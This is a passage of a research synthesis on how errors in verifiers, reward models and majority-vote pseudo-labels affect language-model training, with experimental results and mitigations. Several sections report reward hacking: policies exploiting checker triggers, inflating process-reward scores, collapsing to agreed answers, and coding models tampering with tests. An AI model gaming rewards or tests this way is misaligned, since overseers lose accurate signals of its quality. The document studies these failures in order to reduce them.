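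Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small open models on arithmetic, using a perfect checker to which they deliberately added different kinds of error. Random errors and consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models could still earn rewards by answering correctly in a form that the checker accepted. Consistent false positives led to a plateau or a collapse.

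The outcome depended on what the policy had to do to earn the false reward. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and otherwise reasoned much as before. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the reward could no longer improve accuracy. When the accepted word was "python", the policy began writing program code followed by invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

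Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by comparing the true quality of answers that contain the trigger with the average. When those answers are worse, training tends to collapse if the trigger is common at the start, but a rare trigger usually fades before it does much harm.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final policy's quality. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted only those on one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the final policy was worse than when it accepted those on both sides. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

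These findings come from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model and few use a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Most tasks are mathematical.

### Wrong labels taken from the model's own errors

A wrong best-of-N pick is always an answer the policy itself wrote. The closest reinforcement learning test of using such answers as labels is Zhu and Kang's (2026) *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as well from an answer key made of its own wrong answers as from a correct key. Zhu and Kang rechecked that key and removed 16.4% of its entries, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B to match its own wrong answers on the remaining 12,769 problems.

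The policy trained on wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition mathematics than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang found that every error rate they tested lowered the score, with the loss growing from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

They attribute the loss to a "confirmation bias loop". The policy already favoured many of the wrong answers, so it earned 149% more reward on average than when training on correct labels. Its outputs also became less varied, which made it less likely to find a correct solution.

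On these training problems, J is negative because the key rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones. Yet the policy's single-attempt accuracy on the tests ended slightly above the untrained model's. The theory describes how answers to a training question change and doesn't cover general habits, such as formatting, that carry over to other questions.

With several attempts per problem, the policy did worse than the untrained model, by up to 6.1%. This lower coverage leaves fewer correct candidates to select from in the next best-of-N round, however good the reward model is.

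In Zhu and Kang's experiment, labels copied from the model's own errors did less harm than random numbers, which left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The experiment also used labels that were wrong on every question and never changed, whereas majority-vote labels can change as the policy does. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which majority-vote labels drove accuracy to zero. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of such collapses.

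### A process reward model as the only reward

The errors in those experiments came from researchers or from a faulty answer key. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tested a real reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by comparing two ways of training policies with GRPO. One run rewarded correct final answers, and the other rewarded the product of the process reward model's step scores, without checking the answer.

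| Policy | Test | Trained on checked answers | Trained on step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 71.11% | 31.16% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 39.80% | 14.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 92.33% | 92.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 61.67% | 61.00% |

The small policy scored 71.11% on GSM8K when trained with the answer check and 31.16% when trained with the reward model instead. The larger policy was almost unaffected by the change, so the result doesn't show that a process reward model always ruins the policy trained on it.

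The small policy's failure looks like reward hacking. On a set of hard problems, the reward model's scores rose quickly during training while the share of correct answers stayed close to zero. The trained policy's solutions had an average score of 0.51 from the reward model used in training but 0.03 from another, Math-Shepherd. In an example from the paper, a solution with neatly numbered steps scored well despite a basic reasoning error.

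Training with a weaker reward model, Math-Shepherd, did less damage than training with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is better at finding errors in fixed solutions, but a policy trained to raise its scores could still exploit it.

### What carries over to training on picked answers

The formula for the share of correct labels applies directly to fine-tuning on accepted answers. So does the boundary at J = 0, since filtering raises the share of correct answers exactly when t is greater than f. Random errors still only slow learning under idealised conditions, where the policy perfectly imitates its accepted answers and the verifier makes fresh random errors each round. With t/f = 4, the odds of a correct answer then quadruple each round, and a policy that starts at 5% correct rises to 17%, 46% and then 77%.

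If the verifier gives a particular answer the same verdict every time, the first round has the same result, but later rounds add nothing because the policy already writes only answers that the verifier accepts, 17% of which are correct. More rounds can average out random errors, but not errors that the verifier repeats.

Fine-tuning is less resistant to wrong labels than reinforcement learning is. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same imperfect speech recognition labels. The labels were transcripts of 54 hours of banking calls, produced by the model Whisper. The researchers either fine-tuned a second model on these transcripts or used GRPO, where the second model wrote four transcripts of each recording and was rewarded for those closest to Whisper's.

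The fine-tuned model reproduced nearly all of the wrong words in Whisper's transcripts. The model trained with GRPO reproduced 68% of them in transcripts with one error and 27% in transcripts with more than ten. When the labels came from the weakest version of Whisper, the fine-tuned model had a word error rate of 32.1%, compared with 14.1% for the GRPO model.

GRPO copied fewer errors because it can reinforce a wrong word only if the policy writes it. If none of the four samples contains the word, they all lose the same amount of reward, and subtracting the group's average cancels this penalty. Before this training, the second model wrote a given wrong word in only 10% to 30% of its samples, since different models tend to make different mistakes.

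Best-of-N labels lack most of this protection. The policy wrote the wrong pick itself, so the mistake is already among its samples and GRPO can reinforce it. In the multiplication example, one of the four candidates answered 398, and using 398 as the label gave that candidate the only positive advantage in the group. Fine-tuning trains the model toward a wrong answer wherever the label came from, because the loss treats every word of the chosen answer as a target.

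The order of training also matters. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned on Whisper's labels before using GRPO, the wrong words appeared in over 95% of the samples. The samples were so alike that their rewards barely differed, so GRPO could correct little. With the weakest labels, the error rate was 22.8%, much worse than with GRPO alone. With correct transcripts, fine-tuning first gave the best result. Fine-tuning on picked answers before reinforcement learning may therefore make the wrong picks harder to remove.

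Training on picked answers is safer than online reinforcement learning in one respect. During online reinforcement learning, the policy can find a new way to get false rewards, and training can reinforce it thousands of times in a single run. A fixed set of picks contains only mistakes that the earlier policy had already made, so the policy can exploit the reward model further only when the developer samples and scores again.

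### How errors compound over rounds

Repeated rounds bring back much of that danger, because the policy changes while the reward model stays the same. Suppose the policy gives one of three answers to a question. The reward model scores the correct answer 2, a common wrong answer 1 and a rare wrong answer 3. The developer uses best-of-4, and the policy imitates the selected answers perfectly.

| After round | Rare wrong answer (score 3) | Correct answer (score 2) | Common wrong answer (score 1) | Average score |
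|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 30% | 65% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 19% | 64% | 18% | 2.01 |
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 0.1% | 2.56 |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 2.96 |

The first round of training more than doubles accuracy, but after the third the model almost never gives the correct answer. The average score rises throughout, so a developer watching only the score would think the model was steadily improving. The reward model's ranking never changes, but the one answer it misranks is rare at first and later becomes the most common. Accuracy would fall more slowly if the model imitated the selected answers less exactly.

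Restarting from the original model each round only partly solves the problem, because the fresh copy has none of the previous round's weights but still learns from answers that the previous round's policy wrote. Wang, Li and Lu (2024), in *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, restarted this way to avoid overfitting when they trained small models on their own solutions. They also discarded every solution whose final answer didn't match a known answer, which a loop with only a reward model cannot do. Methods such as West-of-N can also pass on errors by training the next reward model on the current one's choices.

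Direct evidence of growing error rates is limited and comes from reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of medical questions in which a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. During training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend.

A few bad examples in fine-tuning data can also affect later training. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on coding solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models without this fine-tuning also learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off.

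### A reward quirk that reached fine-tuning data

OpenAI has described a similar path from reward to training data in its deployed models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI later traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same task.

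The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only when training that personality, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures. Creature words then became more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs went into later fine-tuning data, which made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

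This case shows that a quirk in a reward can spread beyond the setting where developers used the reward and enter the next model's training examples. But it involved style and reinforcement learning rather than wrong answers and best-of-N selection, and OpenAI didn't measure how much of the increase came from the fine-tuning data. The habit was also unusually easy to detect because anyone could search for the word "goblin", and a word search wouldn't find a preference for solutions that skip a step.

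## Is a reward model a better source of labels than a majority vote?

On mathematics problems and logic puzzles, training on majority-vote labels has produced better policies than training on labels from a reward model, and voting needs no second model. A majority vote uses the candidates' most common final answer as the pseudo-label. When that answer is wrong, training on it makes the policy more likely to repeat the mistake. Selecting the correct answer then requires a judge with independent information, such as a reward model.

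### How a vote picks the label

The four candidates for 17 × 24 answered 398, 408, 408 and 418. The correct answer, 408, has the most votes, so the vote labels the question correctly. The reward model chose 398 because it scored that candidate too highly, whereas a vote rarely selects a mistake that only one candidate makes.

Suppose a model generates twelve candidate answers to a harder question. Five are correct, and the other seven all make the same mistake. The vote picks the wrong answer by seven to five. A reward model picks the right one if it gives its highest score to any of the five correct candidates. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote reduces dozens of candidates to a single label and discards every minority answer, including any that are correct.

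With many candidates, a majority vote picks the policy's most likely answer, so the label is correct when the policy gives the correct answer more often than its most common wrong one. A policy that is right only 30% of the time can therefore produce good labels if its errors are spread across many different answers. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, even a rare mistake can become the label if the reward model overrates it.

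*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two causes of a wrong vote. Sometimes the policy's most likely answer is wrong. At other times the most likely answer is right, but another answer happens to lead among the N candidates. With only two possible answers, the chance that the sample's leader differs from the policy's is at most

exp(−2N(p − ½)²).

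More candidates reduce this sampling noise but cannot correct a policy that favours the wrong answer. If each candidate has a 60% chance of being right, the vote is right 79% of the time with 15 candidates and about 95% with 63. If that chance is 40%, the vote is right 21% of the time with 15 candidates and about 5% with 63, which is worse than picking one candidate at random.

### A direct comparison

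Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, trained some Llama-3 8B models on labels from a reward model and others on labels from a majority vote. They used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a loss that combines DPO and imitation of the preferred answer.

For the vote, they sampled eight candidates per mathematics question and preferred one with the most common final answer to one with the least common. In the first round, they dropped questions where the leading answer had less than half the votes. They weighted each pair by its vote margin divided by eight, so a pair with six votes against one had a weight of 5/8. For the reward model, they used ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, preferred the highest-scoring candidate to the lowest-scoring one, and gave every pair a weight of 1.

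The table shows the accuracy of single answers after training. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| Reward model, one round | 48.7% | 18.1% | 11.3% |
| Reward model, two rounds | 50.1% | 18.1% | Not reported |
| Majority vote, one round | 61.0% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| Majority vote, two rounds | 63.9% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
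| Answer key, two rounds | 64.3% | 20.3% | Not reported |

After two rounds, voting came within a percentage point of the answer key on both mathematics tests. The reward model, ArmoRM, led only on MATH, and only after the first round. It had an advantage there because its training data included the GSM8K and MATH training questions. Its training data did not include ZebraLogic, and its labels did not improve the policy's accuracy on those puzzles.

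The weighting explains part of the difference. Without it, one round of training on vote labels gave 58.5% on GSM8K, about ten points more than reward model labels gave with nearly the same number of questions. The two sources were much closer on MATH, where unweighted vote labels gave 15.9% after one round and 18.7% after two. The MATH comparison is also less direct, because Prasad and colleagues added questions written by a language model only to the vote's training set.

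Training on majority-vote labels required the extra questions because voting often gave no usable label. Only about 600 of the 6,700 MATH training questions passed the vote filter in the first round, whereas the reward model labelled about 6,400. Lowering the filter's threshold to 10% of the votes let all 6,700 questions through, but reduced accuracy after training from 17.4% to 15.4%. Raising it to 70% left fewer than 700 pairs in total, and accuracy fell to 14.8%.

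When Prasad and colleagues checked both sources against the answer keys, ArmoRM ranked a wrong answer above a right one more often than voting did on all three datasets. Voting produced more ties, which had zero weight in training. Much of voting's advantage may therefore come from producing ties on pairs that ArmoRM ranked unreliably.

This result may not hold for reward models that are stronger or more specialised than ArmoRM, which dates from 2024. AceMath-7B-RM, for example, rarely accepted wrong mathematics answers in El Mansouri and colleagues' test. The advantage can also change during training, as it did when the Math-Shepherd reward model lost its lead over voting.

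### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

Reinforcement learning can repeat the majority vote after each update, using new answers from the updated policy. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, does this on test questions without the correct answers. For each question, the policy writes 64 answers, the most common final answer becomes the label, and GRPO rewards 32 of the answers according to whether they match it. On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0%.

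On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, only 37% of the early labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right, but 92% of the rewards were. A reward counts as right if the candidate would have received the same reward under the true answer. When the label is wrong, a candidate with a different wrong answer still correctly earns 0. Only candidates that match the wrong label or have the true answer get the wrong reward.

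These errors were rare because the model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of its predictions. Correct labels produce no wrong rewards, so all the errors come from the 63% of questions with wrong labels. An overall error rate of 8% therefore means that about 13% of the candidates for those questions received the wrong reward.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) reports the same effect, although it puts the rewards in the model's context instead of using them to change its weights. On AIME 2024, 16.6% of its labels were right, compared with 71.7% of its rewards.

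However, reward accuracy makes these labels look better than they are. If a policy is right 10% of the time, giving every answer a reward of 0 would be 90% accurate and would teach the policy nothing. When a label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

GRPO also gives each of those answers a large push when few candidates agree. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that if a share f of the candidates matches the label, each of them has an advantage of

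√((1 − f)/f).

Each matching candidate has an advantage of 3.87 if two of 32 candidates match, but only 0.58 if 24 match. A weaker consensus therefore has a larger effect per matching candidate, although fewer candidates match.

Yan and colleagues avoid this by labelling an answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise rare answers that the policy wrote with unusually high uncertainty. With 32 candidates per question, their method raised Qwen2.5-3B from 1.9% to 8.4% on AIME 2025, while ordinary voting raised it to 2.6%. The gap between the two methods is less than two of the 30 problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did better with their method, scoring 26.9% against 16.8%. The smaller model did slightly worse than with ordinary voting on the Minerva test. Since the method changes the rewards in several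 ways, these results don't show how much of the gain comes from declining to label.

### When agreement replaces correctness

Rewarding agreement makes the leading answer more common, whether or not it is right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the policy gives the leading answer with probability s, and the KL penalty has weight β, training fully on one round of votes would multiply the odds, s/(1 − s), by e^(1/β).

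Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer leads with a probability of 40%, and the correct answer has 30%. Over three updates, the wrong answer rises to 64%, 83% and then 93%, while the correct one falls to 3.5%. He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability approaches 100%, assuming that the leading answer never changes and that every update strengthens it. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

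They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset. At first, vote labels worked at least as well as correct answers on three competition tests. Later, the voting reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of correct rewards fell, which is reward hacking. Changing the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of candidates affected when this happened, but performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

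Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had seen a similar collapse with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on vote labels worked as well as training on correct ones when the questions came from MATH or older AIME problems. With DAPO as the training data, vote labels raised accuracy on other tests for 400 to 600 steps, and then it dropped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earns the highest possible reward because all the candidates agree. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled questions to decide when to stop training.

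High agreement does not mean the labels are good. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a run in which accuracy fell to zero. The labels were almost all wrong throughout, yet the average share of candidates giving the leading answer rose to nearly 100%. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "extinction window" for the period when the correct answer loses its majority. It tracks the leading answer's share of candidates on each question and how often the label has recently changed, neither of which requires an answer key.

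Short runs on few questions can avoid collapse. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Accuracy on other tests rose even when they chose 32 problems on which the initial vote was almost always wrong, so better test scores are not evidence of correct labels. The researchers suggest that training on so few problems changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its behaviour much elsewhere.

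The reliability of vote labels also depends on the starting model. With vote labels, the share of correct rewards fell to nearly zero for Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200 steps, but stayed above 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

A fixed reward model does not score an answer higher just because the policy repeats it. To raise its score without improving, the policy has to produce answers that the reward model overrates, as in the learnable errors described earlier. With voting, any answer the candidates agree on becomes the label, whether or not it is correct.

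### Weighting votes by score

Weighted voting combines the two methods. It adds up the reward model's scores for all the candidates that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

In the example with twelve candidates, suppose the scores are estimated probabilities of being correct. The five correct candidates average 0.6 and the seven wrong ones average 0.4. The correct answer wins on total score, 3.0 to 2.8, although it would lose an ordinary vote. To win, the correct candidates' average score must be more than 7/5 times the wrong ones'.

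A single overrated candidate has less influence in weighted voting than in best-of-N selection. If one of the seven wrong candidates scored 1.0 and the other six scored 0.3, best-of-N would choose the wrong answer unless a correct candidate also scored 1.0. Weighted voting would still choose the correct answer, by 3.0 to 2.8. As the number of candidates grows, weighted voting depends on each answer's frequency and average score, not on its most extreme score.

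Weighted voting needs scores with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry reward models do not provide. Converting the four scores for 17 × 24 to the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ gives 0.87 for 398 and a total of 1.44 for the two 408s, so 408 wins. Subtracting 5 from every score first would not change the model's preference probabilities, but the totals would become 0.043 for 398 and 0.035 for 408, so 398 would win. Scores from a model trained to classify answers as right or wrong are better suited to weighted voting.

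In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting, best-of-N and weighted voting. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter policies to solve problems and to judge whether a solution was correct, using the correctness labels from reinforcement learning. They scored each solution by the probability the policy gave to "Yes". On AIME 2024, with eight or more candidates, weighted voting beat both other methods. The test had only 30 problems and did not measure the effect of training a policy on the chosen answers.

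Evidence on training comes from a related method that weights each solution's vote by the policy's own confidence. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates this confidence by measuring how strongly the policy favours a few possible next tokens and averaging over the solution. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong answer has three of eight votes and the correct answer has two, but the correct answer wins because the policy was more confident in those two solutions.

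Across four models, this method's average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 1.8 to 4.4 percentage points higher than that of the majority-vote method in *TTRL*. It did worse in only one of the 16 combinations of model and test. The method also gives different groups of candidates their own labels, which may account for some of the gain. Because the weights come from the policy, the method still favors mistakes that the policy makes confidently.

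### Which questions suit which labels

Voting requires final answers that a program can extract and compare. Two good summaries or proofs almost never match. Even with logic puzzles, where the answer is a completed table, exact matches were so rare that Prasad and colleagues initially accepted any table that appeared twice among 16 candidates. A reward model can score any text, so it can supply labels for tasks where voting doesn't work.

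A vote also selects only a final answer, which leaves open which solution to train on. Prasad and colleagues picked at random among the candidates that reached the winning answer, which can put flawed reasoning in the training set. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, solutions with widely shared answers often contained wrong reasoning even when the answer was right.

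Jang and colleagues had the policy estimate the probability that its own reasoning and answer were correct, and trained it to prefer the solutions it rated higher. Compared with training on vote labels, this changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.2 percentage points across four tests and two models. Because the policy judged its own solutions, the small gains come from examining the reasoning rather than from another model's judgment. The Qwen2.5-Math loop uses a weighted vote to find plausible solutions and the reward model to rank them.

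Voting usually takes less compute and data than using a reward model. Reinforcement learning already generates 16 to 64 answers per question, and Shafayat and colleagues note that voting on them therefore takes no extra compute. A reward model needs its own training data and must score every candidate. However, it can choose between two candidates with different answers, which would tie in a vote.

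The main argument for a reward model is that it can add information the policy lacks. A vote uses only the policy's answers, so it can't distinguish a common mistake from a common correct answer. But a reward model is not fully independent of the policy if it started as a copy of it or learned from similar data. Seven candidates are also more likely to share a plausible mistake than an obvious one, and reward models tend to miss plausible mistakes.

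Majority votes and reward models both have trouble with hard questions. *TTRL*, which trains on majority-vote labels, gained 45 percentage points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but only 17 on the hardest. The answers also became 44% to 73% shorter, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer within the length limit. When votes are scattered, a developer can tell that the label is unreliable, whereas choosing the highest-scoring candidate always produces a label without that warning. If the vote and the reward model choose different final answers to a question with only one correct answer, the developer knows without an answer key that at least one of them is wrong.

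## What reduces the harm done by reward-model errors?

Developers can reduce the harm from reward-model errors when they select answers, decide which ones to keep as labels, and train on those labels. A more careful selection rule can stop best-of-N from choosing rare answers that score far too high, but it does little about mistakes that the policy makes often and the reward model regularly overrates. Correcting those mistakes takes outside evidence, such as a known correct answer or a proof. Most tests of selection rules evaluate only the selected answers, so the claim that these rules also help a policy trained on those answers is an inference.

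### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those they learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for such answers before choosing a winner. They measure unfamiliarity with a second, lighter network called the predictor. It reads the same question and answer as the reward model and learns to reproduce the reward model's internal state at one layer. Its training data are ordinary answers from the policy, without any labels. The predictor's error is small on answers like these and usually larger on unusual ones. If r is the reward-model score, e the squared prediction error and λ the weight of the penalty, the method picks the candidate with the highest

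r − λe.

In the multiplication example, the wrong answer 398 scored 1.9 and the best correct solution scored 1.2. Suppose their prediction errors were 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores would be 1.0 and 1.1, and best-of-N would select the correct solution.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on up to 512 answers per question, generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored by the open reward model OASST. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives accuracy at N = 512, with the best accuracy at any N in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks.

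| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline at large N. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model's scores did harm there, which the combined rule reduced but did not eliminate.

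The penalty takes two extra network passes per candidate, which can run in parallel with the scoring. Its effect also depends on what the predictor learns to reproduce. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal state, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 74.9% instead of 81.0%, with the same weight on the penalty.

The predictor learns from both the policy's right and wrong answers, so a common mistake looks as familiar as a common correct solution. The penalty can also lower the score of a correct solution that uses an unusual method. This could be especially harmful when selecting training data, because the policy has more to learn from solutions it rarely writes.

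### Selecting less aggressively

A developer can also limit the damage by drawing fewer candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward while the reward-model score keeps rising. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this point from answers that have both a reward-model score and a true reward.

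The calculation weights each answer by its rank. An answer that scores higher than a share u of the policy's answers gets the weight N u^(N − 1). Averaging the true rewards with these weights gives the expected true reward at any N, and the developer uses the N where this is highest. Khalaf and colleagues argue that the curve of expected true reward against N has at most one peak, which would make the best N easy to find. That holds if the true reward rises and then falls as the score increases. If the true reward rises and falls several times, the curve can have several peaks, so it is safer to calculate all of it.

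HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which keeps N fixed but picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the multiplication example, λ = 5 would select the wrong answer, 398, 97% of the time. With λ = 1, this falls to 52%, and one of the two correct solutions is selected 42% of the time. But on questions where the top-scoring candidate is correct, lowering λ makes wrong answers more likely to be selected.

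A third option, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of candidates, equal to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Since μ need not be a whole number, a developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly. When scores are uniformly distributed, the method comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible tradeoff between expected score and KL divergence.

All three methods add little computation, but tuning them requires true rewards. A developer without an answer key would have to tune on other questions and hope the setting transfers. Each method also has to use one setting for all questions, although the best N varies by question.

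### Stopping when the low scores are more spread out

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that sets N separately for each question and needs no labels. It follows from their finding that accuracy eventually falls as N grows when wrong answers score lower on average than correct ones but their scores vary more.

1. Draw at least 32 candidates and score them.
2. Fit two normal distributions to the scores.
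3. Treat the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
4. If the lower distribution has the larger standard deviation, use the two means and standard deviations to calculate the turnover point N*.
5. Stop if the number of candidates has reached N*. Otherwise draw more and repeat from step 2, up to the planned budget.

The rule limits the decline but does not give the best N. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, accuracy peaked near N = 16, far below N* = 259.

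The results on real scores are consistent with this. With the reward model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and a budget of 8,192 candidates, the rule raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0% and used 32% fewer samples. On the problems where more candidates eventually hurt, it raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6%, but using only 32 candidates would have given 19.0%. With three Skywork reward models and the same budget, the rule used 21% to 28% fewer samples and hardly changed overall accuracy.

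Step 3 can mix up the score distributions of correct and wrong answers, because the rule has no information about which answers are correct. Wrong answers had the higher mean score in 11.1% of the cases Yano and colleagues checked. When wrong answers also have the larger spread, the rule never stops early, although accuracy falls throughout. When correct answers have the larger spread instead, the rule stops sampling before accuracy can recover. This second combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. Requiring a gap of at least 1.0 between the means reduced that to 0.4%, but also reduced the share of cases where stopping could help from 71% to 57%. The two fitted distributions may also separate answers by something other than correctness, such as length.

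### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models, while with the lowest score an answer is selected only if every model rates it highly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the models share some errors. Ensembles worked better when the models came from separate pre-training runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

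The benefit depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If each model's error has variance v and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of k scores has an error variance of

v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

If the models' errors were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging nine models would cut the variance to a ninth. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, however, nine frontier language-model judges were worth only about two independent votes. By the formula, ρ was therefore about 0.44, and adding more such judges could never raise their worth above 1/ρ, or about 2.3 independent votes. Methods that allow for the correlation closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting in that study.

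Scoring with an ensemble of k reward models takes k times as much compute as scoring with one. A developer would gain more from members with different training data and base models than from extra copies of the same model.

### Dropping doubtful picks

After selection, the developer can discard picks that are likely to be wrong. A low score is one sign of an error, if scores are comparable across questions. Another is a small margin, which is the gap in score between the top candidate and the best candidate with a different final answer. The margin works even with Bradley–Terry scores, which have no fixed zero. In the multiplication example, the margin is 0.7, which corresponds to a 67% chance that the top candidate is preferred. Requiring an 80% chance, or a margin of at least 1.39, would drop the question and avoid the wrong label.

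*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy rose sharply with its margin. The judge, Qwen3-14B, compared pairs of answers and gave its verdict in a single token, A or B. The margin was the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the two tokens.

When the margin was small, Zhu and colleagues had the system judge the pair again with written reasoning instead of dropping it. On RM-Bench, the trained system scored 74.8% with single-token verdicts and 84.2% when it always reconsidered. It scored 81.9% when it reconsidered only if the margin was below 5, the point at which one verdict is about 148 times as likely as the other. This approach could recover some questions that a filter would discard, although they did not test it on training data for a policy.

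A margin rule catches cases where the reward model's top scores are close, but it can't catch an answer that the reward model overrates by a wide margin. A larger N makes selecting such an answer more likely.

### Cleaner labels, fewer hard questions

Filters tend to remove hard questions, because reward models make more mistakes on them and give smaller margins.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
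|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, right picks | 475 | 436 |
| Easy questions, wrong picks | 25 | 14 |
| Hard questions, right picks | 200 | 60 |
| Hard questions, wrong picks | 300 | 40 |
| Share of picks that are right | 67.5% | 90% |

The filter removes 83% of the wrong picks, but also 70% of the correct solutions to hard questions. The policy already solves most of the easy questions, so it may learn less from the cleaner batch.

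Filtering too loosely or too strictly can lower accuracy. Adding rarely solved questions lowered it in Rao and colleagues' test, and an overly strict vote threshold lowered it in Prasad and colleagues'. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, training on majority-vote labels collapsed, but it remained stable when the researchers simulated an ideal filter by using the answer key to remove only the wrong labels.

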